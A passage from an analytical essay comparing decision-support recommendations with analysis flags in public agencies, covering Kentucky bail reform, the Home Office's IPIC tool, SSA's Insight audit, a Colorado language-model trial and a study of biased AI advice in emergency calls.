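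A difference-in-differences analysis compares low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk cases before and after the law. If something else, such as crowded jails, had made judges more lenient that June, high-risk defendants would probably have benefited too, but they didn't. Lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%, an increase of about half, and it rose at every score from 0 to 13. The main weakness is that the data cover less than three months before the law, which is a short period for checking whether the two groups had been moving in parallel.

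Albright's other comparison, called difference-in-discontinuities, uses only defendants near the cut-off. Someone with 13 points is nearly as risky as someone with 14, but after June 2011 only the defendant with 13 points came with a recommendation. Defendants just below the cut-off were then 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. This is partly because the judge hears "moderate" for one defendant and "high" for the other, and because a felony record is more common just above the cut-off. But those differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points, or about 40% of the 16% rate of lenient bail for defendants with 14 points.

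### Separating the recommendation from the score

Both comparisons may overstate the recommendation's effect, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which they had previously been free to ignore. A judge who first considered the risk level in June 2011 might have become more lenient because of a "moderate" score alone.

Albright estimated how many judges were already using the risk levels by looking at the cut-off between low and moderate risk. The label judges heard changed at that cut-off, but the recommendation stayed the same because the law recommended lenient bail for both groups.

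| Cut-off | Gap in lenient bail before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low to moderate: only the label differs | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Moderate to high: the label differs, and after the law the recommendation too | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |

The "low" label had 80% as much effect before the law as after it (7.9 divided by 9.9). If all judges react to labels in much the same way, they were already using the labels in about 80% of cases, and the law extended their use to the rest.

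The label could explain at most the whole 6.5-point gap that existed at the upper cut-off before the law. Since only 80% of cases produced that gap, the label's full effect there is at most 6.5/0.8, or 8.1 points. A fifth of that is 1.6 points. So the recommendation by itself accounts for between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which is a rise in lenient bail of 30–40% for these marginal defendants. (The 50% rise covers all low- and moderate-risk defendants, so the raw figure to compare with this range is the 40% at the cut-off.)

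The range is less certain than it looks. It accounts for uncertainty about the strength of the label's effect but not for sampling error, and the estimates from before the law are noisy. It also assumes that judges had been using the labels equally often at both cut-offs.

Another of Albright's tests avoids these assumptions. Some defendants faced only misdemeanour charges and had none of the checklist's risk factors. A judge could tell from a short phone call that they were low risk, so it is hard to see what she could have learned from the label. The share of this group given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, which makes this the most convincing result in the study.

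But judges still demanded money or ordered detention in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended lenient bail. Because Albright measured bail decisions, the study shows how far judges moved towards the legislature's policy, but not whether they released the right people.

David Hausman (2024) found an even larger shift at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which detains people it may deport. As Albright reports, ICE's release rate fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its risk tool. However, ICE changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so officers may have released fewer people because the tool no longer recommended release, or because it now rated the same people as more dangerous. Separating these effects would require a group of detainees affected by only one of the changes, as in Kentucky, but ICE had no such group. Hausman's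 result is consistent with Albright's but adds little independent evidence that removing the recommendation caused the drop.

### Blame and its rivals

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects the official from blame. As McKay points out, only lenient mistakes are visible. A newspaper may report that a judge released someone who then committed a crime, but nobody finds out if she jailed someone who would have behaved. Once the law was in effect, a Kentucky judge whose decision went wrong could say that she had followed the legislature's recommendation.

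Albright's model assumes that judges care only about damage to their reputations. In an example with invented numbers, a judge thinks there is a 20% chance that a defendant will miss court or reoffend if she releases him without money bail. The blame would do 10 units of damage to her reputation, so the expected damage from lenient bail is 2 units. If she demands money, there is a 50% chance that he can't pay and stays in jail, which would do 3 units of damage. The expected damage is then 1.5 units, so she demands money. A recommendation of lenient bail reduces the blame from 10 units to 6. This lowers the expected damage from lenient bail to 1.2 units, so she grants it, although her estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

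If recommendations only conveyed information about risk, Kentucky's law should have had almost no effect on judges who already knew the risk level. The result for obviously low-risk defendants makes that account hard to defend. But several other explanations predict the same rise as the blame account:

- Judges may have followed the recommendation because it came from the legislature, and they thought they ought to respect its policy.
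- A judge who departed from the recommendation had to give a reason. A few words such as "flight risk" were enough, but even a small effort might matter in a call that lasts a few minutes.
- The recommendation may have become the default, the option people take unless something stands out.

Albright rightly claims only that the results are consistent with the blame account. Some anecdotes support that account. Judges in New York have said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for his removal over low bail for a man who later killed, and critics complained that the bail did not match the man's risk assessment.

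The results for obviously low-risk defendants are a slight problem for the theory, though. Judges had little blame to fear from releasing them, yet lenient bail rose about as much for them as for everyone else. A better test would require reasons from a randomly chosen group of judges, or compare elected judges' decisions shortly before an election with their decisions long after one.

If the small effort of giving a reason caused most of the rise, an agency could remove most of the pressure to follow the recommendation by changing a form. But if judges were mainly avoiding blame, the pressure would remain as long as a recommendation was on the record. A recommendation to detain would then be especially hard to ignore, because a judge who went against it would be easier to blame than if the tool had recommended nothing. Kentucky's law never recommended detention, so Albright's study can't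 show how strong that effect would be.

These explanations could all apply even when the recommendation is wrong. Albright cites a study of sentencing guidelines by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), which looked at cases where someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence. It found that judges' sentences shifted in the direction of the error.

### IPIC and the rule about reasons

The UK Home Office, the country's interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which immigration case an official should work on next and what action to consider. The official accepts or rejects the suggestion. According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The campaign group based this on internal documents it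 obtained after a year of freedom of information requests.

The Home Office defended IPIC to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces freedom of information law, in a case about how much of the tool's documentation the ministry could keep secret. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office said that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for acceptance or rejection. It also said that accepting a recommendation has no effect until an official enters the action in another system. These arguments do not contradict the claim about reasons, but the evidence for that claim is still Privacy International's reading of partly redacted documents.

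Privacy International and the Home Office also disagree about what IPIC recommends. Privacy International says the training materials mention deportations, bail conditions and the EU Settlement Scheme, under which EU citizens can apply to stay in Britain. The Home Office replies that IPIC never proposes granting or refusing an application or bail, and only suggests which case to move forward. The Commissioner, who had read the withheld material, accepted this. So IPIC probably recommends next steps rather than final outcomes. But a wrong next step can still harm someone with a right to stay if it starts enforcement action against them. Privacy International reports that the Home Office has listed thousands of people with incorrect names, photographs or immigration status.

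A rule that requires reasons only for overrides makes overriding more work than agreeing. It discourages good and bad overrides alike, so it can lower both the catch rate and the false override rate. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, 585 errors remained after review. If the rule halved both rates, the tool's uncorrected errors would rise from 300 to 400, while the errors reviewers introduce would fall from 285 to about 143, for a total of about 543.

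The rule could improve accuracy overall if reviewers often override by mistake. It would still do more harm than good if the 100 extra uncorrected errors were wrongful enforcement actions and the errors it prevented were mostly missed chances to act. The Home Office's annual checks can't show whether the rule would help, because they sample data from the tool's business rules and don't test the officials who apply them.

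Requiring reasons only for rejections also distorts the records. A manager can use officials' reasons for rejecting recommendations to find faults in the tool, but an acceptance without a reason looks the same whether the official spent ten minutes on the file or never opened it. One possible remedy is to require reasons for both choices. An official who notices her mistake late may also be unable to withdraw an acceptance, although she could still have withdrawn a rejection.

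In August 2025 Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second Home Office tool. Computer Weekly reports that the group accused the Home Office of using "design nudges" to get caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny.

The Home Office's assurance that IPIC "provides recommendations only" resembles a defence Albright criticises. After researchers found racial bias in a healthcare algorithm, its developer said the recommendation was "just one of many data elements" that doctors used. Kentucky's judges also had plenty of other information, but the recommendation still changed their decisions.

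### The case for recommending

The same evidence can also support showing officials a recommendation. If officials are too harsh because only their lenient mistakes are visible, a recommendation can push them towards the policy the legislature wants. An unemployment adjudicator has a similar incentive to be harsh, because paying a fraudulent claim may get her into trouble, while an honest claimant she turns down may never appeal. A tool that recommended payment in straightforward cases would give her some protection from blame.

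Recommendations can also make decisions more consistent. Defendants with the same score get the same recommendation whichever judge decides the case, and a legislature can change the advice across a state by adjusting one number. But this consistency depends on officials following the advice.

Starting from a recommended action can also help an official finish a case sooner. However, she saves time mainly by doing less analysis of her own, which also causes her to miss errors.

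The best argument for showing officials a recommendation is that those who override a tool often do worse than the tool. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (National Bureau of Economic Research, 2024) summarises a study by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang of bail decisions in one US city between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges saw a risk score, a recommendation and the information behind them. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of the recommendations to detain high-risk ones. A judge who releases someone against advice takes an obvious risk, so the 54% override rate suggests that fear of blame has limits.

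A judge who overrides a recommendation may disagree about how risky the defendant is or about how much risk is acceptable. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang wanted to evaluate only the first kind of disagreement, so they held each judge's release rate fixed. If a judge released 70% of defendants, they compared the misconduct rate among those people with an estimate of the rate if the algorithm had chosen which 70% to release. On average, the rate was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges, and about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

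This is strong evidence against assuming that overrides improve accuracy. But it doesn't show that these judges would have done better without a tool, or that the city chose the right threshold for recommending detention.

### What the better judges did

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They were similar to their colleagues in demographics, politics and years of experience, though the lower-performing judges were more likely to have worked in law enforcement.

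In a survey, the better judges said they gave weight to factors the algorithm didn't consider, such as substance abuse and the ability to pay bail. They were also more likely to attach conditions such as drug treatment or counselling to a release. The lower-performing judges put more weight on demographic factors, including race, and more often required money for release.

After lower-performing judges heard about an unrelated defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent felony while awaiting trial, their release rates also fell by as much as 12 percentage points in the following work periods. The better judges showed no such pattern.

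The better judges are a good reason to keep the power to override, since they seem to have made good use of facts that the tool left out. An agency could help the others by showing them which facts the tool already includes, so that they don't count the same conviction twice. It could also track how well each reviewer's overrides turn out, since it is unlikely to be able to pick out the good reviewers from their CVs. With few cases per reviewer, though, some will rank near the top by luck.

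### What the measure of error leaves out

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang measured error by misconduct among the people whom judges released. Because they held the release rate fixed, this measure also accounts indirectly for needless detention. Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants. A 2.4-point difference in the misconduct rate means about 17 fewer cases if the algorithm chooses whom to release. Like the judge, the algorithm detains 300 people, so for each extra person it correctly detains, it releases someone who would not have committed misconduct.

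The measure doesn't show whether 700 was the right number to release. A judge could do better than the algorithm at her own release rate and still jail far too many people, or far too few. The right number depends on how harmful it is to jail someone unnecessarily compared with releasing someone who then commits misconduct, and misconduct rates don't measure that.

Counting cases of misconduct also treats them as equally serious. Pretrial misconduct usually means either a new arrest or a missed court date, and a missed hearing is much less serious than a violent assault. A judge who accepts more missed hearings to prevent a few assaults may look worse than the algorithm even if her decisions do less harm.

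Detention, too, harms some people more than others. A week in jail may make one defendant lose his job and leave another's children with nobody to look after them. If a judge releases a single parent with a slightly higher risk score instead of someone with no dependants, the measure records only the extra risk.

Arrest records are also an imperfect measure of crime. Police are likely to arrest more people for the same behaviour in neighbourhoods they patrol more heavily. A judge who discounts arrests from those neighbourhoods may be correcting a bias in the score, but if the police then arrest the defendant again, her decision counts as a mistake under this measure.

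## Flagging missing analysis instead

An agency can avoid choosing a threshold by using a tool that never suggests an outcome. Such a tool compares a file or a draft decision with a standard for what a complete decision contains, and shows an analysis flag wherever the two don't match. Somebody has to write that standard in enough detail for a program to apply it. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) had done much of that work before it built its flagging tool, Insight.

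### The decision that Insight checks

SSA pays benefits to people whose disability keeps them from working. State agencies make the first decision. A claimant who loses can ask for reconsideration, then a hearing before an administrative law judge, then review by SSA's Appeals Council. A successful claim is typically worth about $270,000 over the claimant's lifetime, plus Medicare coverage (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*, 2022). For many years the result depended heavily on the judge. The National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025) cites grant rates from 10% to 90%, though SSA has since made its judges more consistent.

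Every decision on an adult's claim has to follow the same five steps. An audit of Insight, SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019), sets them out:

1. Is the claimant doing substantial paid work? If so, SSA denies the claim.
2. Does she have a severe, medically established impairment that should last at least 12 months or result in death? If not, SSA denies the claim.
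3. Is the impairment as severe as one on SSA's list of about 200 conditions? If so, she is disabled.
4. Can she still do her past work, given the most she can do despite her limitations (her "residual functional capacity")? If so, SSA denies the claim.
5. Could she do any other work, given that capacity and her age, education and experience? If not, she is disabled.

According to Glaze and colleagues, staff in SSA's appeals office studied why the Appeals Council and the courts sent cases back, and found that nearly all the errors were inadvertent. Adjudicators had developed shortcuts that skipped part of the sequence but usually, though not always, led to an acceptable decision. A reminder about the skipped part is a sensible remedy for this kind of mistake, and it doesn't require software that can judge who is disabled.

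### From draft to flag

At the hearing level, a judge writes instructions, a decision writer turns them into a draft, and the judge reviews the draft. The writer can run Insight on the draft with a click.

The program first pulls the findings and reasons out of the text. Templates make this easier because they always put the step 1 finding before the step 2 finding. Insight then fetches facts about the claimant from SSA's case system, such as her date of birth and claim history, and runs about 30 quality checks on the combined information. Some checks apply fixed rules, and others use statistical models trained on past decisions that staff had labelled. When a check fails, the writer sees a flag with links to the relevant policy.

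Some checks compare parts of the decision with each other. For instance, if a draft accepts at step 2 that a claimant has a severe back injury but describes her at step 4 as able to lift anything, one of those findings needs another look. Other checks compare the draft with the case data or with what the rules require a decision to contain.

Insight's flags don't include a suggested remedy. SSA trains staff to treat a flag as a starting point for their own analysis, and the interface reminds them to do so. The appeals office built a separate model to estimate each pending claim's chance of success. It used the estimates to move likely grants up the queue but withheld them from adjudicators to avoid prejudicing the outcome.

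Analysts at the appeals level run Insight on decisions that judges have already issued. They advise an appellate adjudicator whether to let each decision stand, change it or send it back. An error that Insight flags is easier to fix at the hearing level, because the claimant hasn't yet received the decision.

The main limit is that Insight reads the decision and not the whole file. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General, the software could not search a claimant's file for a different start date for her disability. So if a judge overlooked a scan and wrote a consistent decision without it, Insight would probably not flag the omission.

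### An age rule that doesn't fit

One of Insight's checks is whether an age-related rule cited in a decision applies to the claimant. Age matters at step 5 because SSA's published tables, known as the grid rules, direct a result for many combinations of age, education, work history and remaining capacity. Suppose a former scaffolder with a high-school diploma can now do only seated work, and his skills don't carry over to another job. Under the grid rules, he is not disabled at 49 but is disabled at 50.

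A claimant says his disability began at 48. He is 51 when the judge decides the claim, and the draft decision denies it under the rule for people aged 45 to 49. Insight extracts the rule from the draft, retrieves his date of birth and calculates his age at the start and end of the period the decision covers. Because he was over 49 for part of that period, the writer sees a flag and a link to the policy on age.

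The writer then has to find out why, and there are several possibilities:

- She may have picked the wrong row of the table. In that case he is probably entitled to benefits from his fiftieth birthday.
- His insurance may have run out when he was 49. Disability insurance covers only people who became disabled while they were insured, so the rule for younger people would be correct and the denial could stand.
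- The date of birth in the case system may be wrong.

The mismatch is the same in each case, but the right decision differs. A tool that responded to the mismatch by recommending "grant" would be wrong whenever the insurance had lapsed. With the flag, the writer only has to check one date, which takes a minute or two.

The same check could also work against a claimant. If a draft awards benefits to a 48-year-old under the rule for people in their early fifties, the flag may cost him the award. That is as it should be, but it means that an agency can tilt a neutral tool by choosing which decisions to run it on. SSA's hearing offices first required writers to use Insight only on fully favourable decisions, and planned to add unfavourable ones later. During that period, a denial with the wrong age rule could go out without anyone having to run the check, while a grant with the same mistake could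 not. (The writers may also have used the flags to make grants more secure, so it is unclear whether claimants lost by this.)

### What the auditors found

The appeals office tried Insight on volunteers in January 2017 and offered it to all its analysts and adjudicators that August. It then compared cases in which analysts had used the tool with cases in which they hadn't. The study covered about 50,000 cases over five months, and SSA Office of the Inspector General reports these results:

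| Measure | Insight users | Non-users |
|---|---:|---:|
| Errors recorded per case | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Cases that an adjudicator returned to the analyst for quality problems | 12.6% | 21.5% |

Users also finished a case 4.7 days sooner on average, after the office excluded certain delays unrelated to the tool.

A second study audited two of the about 30 flags and found that their precision, the share of flags that are right, was above 86%. That is good for software of this age, but these two flags may not represent the rest. The audit also gives no figure for recall, the share of real problems that get a flag.

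The auditors also surveyed 633 employees who had access to Insight. Of the 302 who replied, 274 had used it. Of those users, 203 (74%) found the flags useful and 219 thought them accurate. In the free-text answers, 71 comments criticised the flags' accuracy or asked for improvements, and 49 said the flags weren't material to the review. One user had found several legal errors in a decision for which Insight had flagged none. Another reported a flag on a finding that already complied with the appeals office's feedback.

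In the appeals office, 75 of 204 users said that Insight made them faster and 15 said it made them slower. In the hearing offices, only 7 of 70 said faster and 16 said slower. One user gave a likely reason for the difference: most of the feedback arrived after the writer had finished, so acting on a flag meant rewriting part of the decision. An analyst reviewing somebody else's decision doesn't have that problem. A flag for writers should therefore appear while they are working on the relevant step.

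### Why users and non-users can't be compared

The audit's figures compare analysts who chose to use Insight with those who didn't. During the study, analysts used it on 55–60% of their cases. If careful analysts were more eager to try it, they would have recorded more errors and had fewer cases returned even if the software had no effect.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose adjudicators return 10% of cases from careful analysts and 25% from hurried ones, whether or not the analysts use Insight. If careful analysts handled 83% of the cases that went through Insight and 23% of the others, the return rates would be about 12.6% and 21.5%, the figures SSA reported. It would be surprising if the mix of analysts differed enough to explain the whole gap, but the study can't show how much of the gap is due to the software. The bias could also run the other way, if analysts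 used Insight mainly for difficult cases.

Users and non-users may also have had different kinds of cases. At the time, Insight didn't handle partially favourable decisions or dismissals. If the study counted these among the non-users' cases, it was partly comparing different types of decisions.

The outcome measures have problems too. Analysts may record errors that aren't real, and those who see more flags will tend to record more errors. Adjudicators, who decided whether to return a case, also used Insight about a quarter of the time. In those cases, an analyst who had dealt with every flag would satisfy an adjudicator looking at the same flags, even if the flags were wrong.

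Even a real effect might not come from the flags. Insight also fills in a summary of the case, works out filing deadlines and creates a partly completed template for the analyst's notes. Those features could easily account for some of the time saved. To find out, SSA would have had to give some staff the reference tools without the flags.

SSA introduced Insight at five hearing sites before the others. If it had picked those sites at random and compared their decisions with those of sites still waiting, any difference would have been much easier to interpret. Instead, the hearing offices counted how often staff used the tool (6,636 times between April and August 2018, including repeat runs on the same draft) and which flags appeared. They didn't compare the quality of decisions written with and without it. They also didn't track whether the Appeals Council sent fewer of those decisions back,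 although they had adopted Insight to reduce these returns. In February 2019, SSA told the auditors that it couldn't guarantee a reduction, because many factors affect whether a case comes back.

The appeals office had stopped tracking performance after the first five months because staff had to update the reports by hand. SSA had spent over $3.4 million on the software by the time of the audit. The policy office hadn't yet reviewed the flags. SSA agreed to have it check that the flags followed the agency's rules, and to develop measures of success.

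### Insight's present state

Staff still appear to be using Insight, though there is little public evidence from the past year. The Social Security Administration's inventory (2024) describes it as alerting hearings and appeals adjudicators in real time, so that they can fix problems before a case moves on. In April 2025 the National Academy of Social Insurance said it was in use at both levels. The federal data catalogue still lists the agency's *INSIGHT* dataset, but that doesn't prove that anyone is running the software.

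Glaze and colleagues wrote in 2022 that SSA's internal studies linked Insight to better and more efficient work, but that formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy and returned cases had been limited. They also noted that many of the flags relied on fairly simple machine learning, so newer language models might find problems that Insight misses.

### Colorado's randomised trial

Colorado's unemployment agency has tested a language model in a way that avoids the problem of volunteers. Its tool suggests topics for follow-up, then drafts questions for the worker or the employer. The trial by Magesh and colleagues, published in March 2026, examined whether adjudicators wrote better questions with this help.

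Eight adjudicators each worked two consecutive weeks, one with the tool and one without it, in random order. They wrote questionnaires for 200 old claims in which the worker had originally reported quitting. Four adjudicators handled each claim, two with the tool and two without, so both conditions included the same people and the same claims. One adjudicator was promoted partway through, which left 788 drafts instead of 800.

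Six members of the agency's quality assurance team and senior management then compared pairs of questionnaires for the same claim and chose which they would rather send. They didn't know who or what had written either one. Some pairs included the questionnaire that the agency had sent at the time, or one that the model had written without editing.

The tool saved an average of four seconds per questionnaire, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.8). Adjudicators saved time on some simple claims, where the tool quickly confirmed that there was little to ask, but on complicated claims, editing the draft took about as much time as the draft had saved. The average number of questions rose from 3.8 to 4.3 (p = 0.002), but the reviewers didn't clearly prefer the questionnaires written with the tool (p = 0.37). An extra half-question is a small burden for one claimant, but an agency should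 expect some benefit from adding it.

Adjudicators followed up on 87% of claims with or without the tool. One worry about a tool like this is that it makes asking questions so easy that adjudicators send them even when the file is already complete, but that didn't happen here.

All eight adjudicators nevertheless called the tool somewhat or very useful, and half thought it saved them time. This should lower confidence in SSA's survey, in which 203 of 274 users were satisfied with Insight. If staff can sincerely like a tool that makes no measurable difference to their work, the survey shows little more than that Insight was tolerable to work with.

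### Why the tool might still help

Reviewers did prefer the model's unedited questionnaires to the agency's historical ones in 54% of comparisons, and the historical ones in 31%. Magesh and colleagues call this a significant improvement, but with 90 comparisons and a p-value of 0.1, the evidence is weak by the usual standard.

They offer three explanations for why a model that seemed to beat the agency's ordinary work didn't help these adjudicators. The participants, whom the agency had selected, may have been more expert than average. The trial may have given them unusually good conditions, with no pressure from a backlog and all the relevant information on one screen. Or they may have taken more care because they knew researchers were studying them (the Hawthorne effect).

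All of these are consistent with another result, that reviewers preferred what the participants wrote without the tool to the historical questionnaires by 56% to 26%. The tool might therefore be more useful in an ordinary week, or during a surge when the agency has just hired hundreds of beginners. But if good conditions explain the improvement, the agency could get much of it from a better screen and a lighter caseload, without a language model. The trial can't distinguish between these possibilities.

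Two adjudicators said that the tool often helped them find topics they would otherwise have missed. They asked 1.1 more questions per claim when they had it, and reviewers strongly preferred their assisted drafts to their unassisted ones (p < 0.001). Their unassisted drafts had been worse than their colleagues', but the gap disappeared when they used the tool.

One would hope for this result from a tool that points out missing analysis, but it comes from only two people. The 96 comparisons behind it can show that these two wrote better questionnaires with the tool, but not that similar adjudicators would. The researchers also formed the group from survey answers that the adjudicators gave after using the tool. People whose work had improved were presumably more likely to say that the tool had helped, so some difference between the groups was to be expected. Magesh and colleagues suggest that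 less experienced staff may benefit most, but they didn't divide the adjudicators by experience, which a new trial could do in advance.

There was little sign that adjudicators simply accepted what the model wrote. They sent 22% of its drafts unchanged and almost entirely rewrote 1%, and reviewers preferred the edited versions to the originals. But editing a draft shows that adjudicators paid attention to the questions on the screen, and the trial didn't separately measure how often they noticed that an important topic was missing from the list. The trial also ended with the questionnaire, so it can't show whether better questions led to fewer rounds of correspondence, faster payments or fewer appeals.

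### Drafts without a flag

The absence of a flag is the most dangerous output of a tool like Insight, because it looks the same whether the draft is complete or the software missed something. Suppose staff write 1,000 drafts and 200 of them leave out a required piece of analysis. With a recall of 70%, the tool flags 140 of those 200 and misses 60. If its precision is 86%, it raises about 163 flags in total (140/0.86), of which 23 are false.

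That leaves 837 drafts with no flag, of which 60 have an omission. The absence of a flag lowers the chance of an omission from 20% to about 7%, but nothing on the screen shows which unflagged drafts are incomplete.

The number of omissions caught depends on how the reviewer treats those 837 drafts. Suppose she would catch half of all omissions, or 100, by reading carefully without any tool. If she corrects every flagged omission and reads the unflagged drafts as carefully as before, she catches 140 plus half of the remaining 60, or 170. If she takes the absence of a flag to mean she can skip a draft, she catches only 140. This form of automation bias leaves 30 more omissions uncorrected in every 1,000 drafts, and the agency is unlikely to notice because its results have still improved.

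A better reviewer can find fewer omissions with the tool than without it. Someone who catches 80% of omissions on her own finds 160 out of 200, but she finds only 140 if she relies on the flags alone. A reviewer who reads only what the tool flags can't catch a larger share of omissions than the tool flags.

The National Academy of Social Insurance describes a related danger for software that helps state examiners with new disability claims. Even a tool that looks only for evidence that supports granting a claim could implicitly recommend denial, because an examiner who sees no such evidence on the screen could infer that she should deny the claim.

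One partial remedy is to display what the software has examined. A line such as "age rule, past work and insured date checked; medical records not checked" is harder to mistake for a general clearance than an empty panel. SSA told its auditors it would work on explaining the precise meaning and limits of each flag, which should help for the same reason. Fully reviewing a random sample of unflagged drafts is also worthwhile, since it is the only way to estimate recall.

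### Alert fatigue

The obvious way to reduce the number of missed omissions is to make the tool more sensitive. The price is more false flags. For the same 1,000 drafts, three possible settings might look like this:

| Setting | Recall | Precision | Total flags | False flags | Omissions without a flag |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict | 50% | 95% | 105 | 5 | 100 |
| Middle | 70% | 86% | 163 | 23 | 60 |
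| Sensitive | 90% | 60% | 300 | 120 | 20 |

The sensitive setting looks best if reviewers check every flag. But people who keep seeing useless alerts start to dismiss them without looking, including the correct ones. This alert fatigue is familiar from hospital prescribing software, where doctors dismiss most warnings about drug interactions. If a reviewer checks every flag under the middle setting but only a random half under the sensitive one, she finds 140 omissions with the middle setting and 90 with the sensitive one, even though the sensitive setting flagged more of them.

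Checks that are accurate individually can still produce too many false alarms together. Suppose a tool runs 30 checks, each of which raises a false alarm on only 2% of sound drafts. If the false alarms are independent, about 45% of sound drafts will get at least one. Each new check looks harmless when proposed, so someone needs to be responsible for the overall false alarm rate.

The problem gets worse as writers improve. If they learn from the flags until only 50 drafts in 1,000 have an omission, the middle setting will produce about 35 correct flags and 27 false ones. Its precision will drop from 86% to 56%, even though the software hasn't changed. An agency that measured precision only at launch would not understand why its staff had stopped trusting the flags.

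A flag can also be accurate and still waste the reviewer's time. The 49 comments that called Insight's flags immaterial were about this problem, not inaccuracy. For example, a draft may lack a required sentence that would never change the result. Such a flag still counts as correct in a measure of precision, so an agency should also record how often staff change the draft after seeing each type of flag. SSA told its auditors in 2018 that it planned to collect this figure.

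### Choosing which flags to show

An agency can rank possible flags by the staff time needed to correct one outcome. This is the time it takes to check a flag, divided by the chance that the flag is right and that fixing the problem changes the result:

minutes per corrected outcome = minutes to check ÷ (precision × share of real problems that affect the result)

Suppose an age-rule flag takes two minutes to check, is right 90% of the time, and changes the result in one in five of the cases where it is right. The agency then spends about 11 minutes for each outcome it corrects. A flag for a missing standard paragraph might take five minutes, be right 60% of the time, and change the result in only one in a hundred of those cases, which comes to about 14 hours per corrected outcome. The first flag should interrupt the writer. The second could go in an optional list, or the template could insert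 the paragraph automatically.

Applying the formula takes some judgement. Outcomes aren't equally important, so a flag that prevents wrongful denials may deserve more staff time than one that prevents small overpayments. A missing explanation can also matter even if the result is right, because a claimant can't sensibly decide whether to appeal a denial without knowing the reasons for it.

These figures don't mean much until staff agree on what counts as an error. SSA's appeals office mapped roughly 2,000 types of decision that its rules allow and made hundreds of changes to procedural guidance that was unclear or imprecise. Glaze and colleagues say this kind of work made staff more likely to accept Insight's flags. If an agency's rules are vague, adjudicators who read them differently from the tool's designer will complain that the tool is inaccurate.

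The agency can run new checks for a few weeks without showing users the results, while experienced staff judge a sample of them. It can then drop the checks that are usually wrong before they damage trust in the agency. It should keep reviewing the list, because a change in the law or in the templates can stop a check from working.

An agency can get ideas for flags from a record of why cases came back on appeal. SSA had such a record, broken down by reason and by court. But an appeals record contains only decisions that somebody challenged. Few people appealed Michigan's fraud findings, so a list of flags drawn from those appeals would have missed errors that mainly affected people who didn't appeal. To find those errors, an agency has to have someone review the files for a random sample of all its decisions, including denials that no one contested.

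## Choosing between a recommendation and a flag

A hypothetical disability claim shows how much the choice between a recommended action and an analysis flag can matter when the software misreads something.

A 46-year-old delivery driver with a damaged spine applies for benefits. The doctor who has treated him for six years writes that he can sit for no more than 2 hours in a working day. That rules out a desk job, so he should get his benefits. But the letter is a poor scan on page 212 of a 300-page file, and the software reads the 2 as a 7. If he could sit for seven hours, he could do a desk job, and the agency would be right to turn him down.

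### Two screens for one claim

In one version of the tool, the official sees this:

> Recommended action: deny. The claimant can do seated work.

To reach the right result, she has to doubt an answer that looks ordinary and find the evidence behind it. Finding it takes a minute if the screen links to page 212, but otherwise she has to search 300 pages. She then has to look at the scan closely enough to see a 2, decide that she believes the doctor, and override the tool, perhaps with a written reason. If she accepts the recommendation, the driver loses. The decision will also look well founded because it cites his own doctor for the seven hours, and an appeal judge will have to spot the misreading too.

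In the other version, the official has drafted a denial herself, based on hospital notes, and the tool compares her draft with the file:

> No finding on the treating doctor's evidence (letter, page 212).

The software has misread the letter here too, but the error makes no difference because the flag depends only on the letter being in the file and missing from the draft. Without having to suspect the software of a mistake, she opens page 212, reads "2 hours", decides how far to trust the doctor, writes a finding and changes the result.

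If the official ignores the flag, the driver still gets a wrongful denial. He has a stronger case on appeal, because a judge can see that the decision never addresses the letter, but he has to appeal first. The agency could instead block any decision with an open flag. If the official then did nothing, the driver would be left waiting without money, which is bad but easier to fix than a denial. But a block also tempts a busy official to type "I considered the letter and found it unpersuasive" without opening it. That would leave the driver worse off than if there had been no flag, because the decision would no longer show that the letter was ignored.

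The example favours the flag, but small changes to the example would remove the flag's advantage. If the software had misclassified the letter as an invoice, it would have raised no flag. If it had read the letter correctly, it would have recommended "grant", and the official could have reached the right result in seconds. With the flag, she would still have had to weigh the doctor's opinion and might have made the wrong decision.

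### Instructions and flags in an emergency

The closest experimental test of this choice comes from emergency mental health care. For *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) recruited 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada and 516 non-experts. Each read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, all about men in a mental health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

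The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim. One group decided without advice, and the other four received it from a language model that the researchers had trained to be either unbiased or much more likely to suggest calling the police for African-American and Muslim men. Some of these participants saw the advice as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help"). Others saw a flag marking the call for risk of violence, or no flag when the model recommended medical help.

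The results below are odds ratios. A figure above 1 means that participants called the police more often for that group of men. For example, if they called the police for 30% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police for about 40% of African-American men.

| Advice | Clinicians, African-American men | Clinicians, Muslim men | Non-experts, African-American men | Non-experts, Muslim men |
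|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Biased instruction | 1.54 | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

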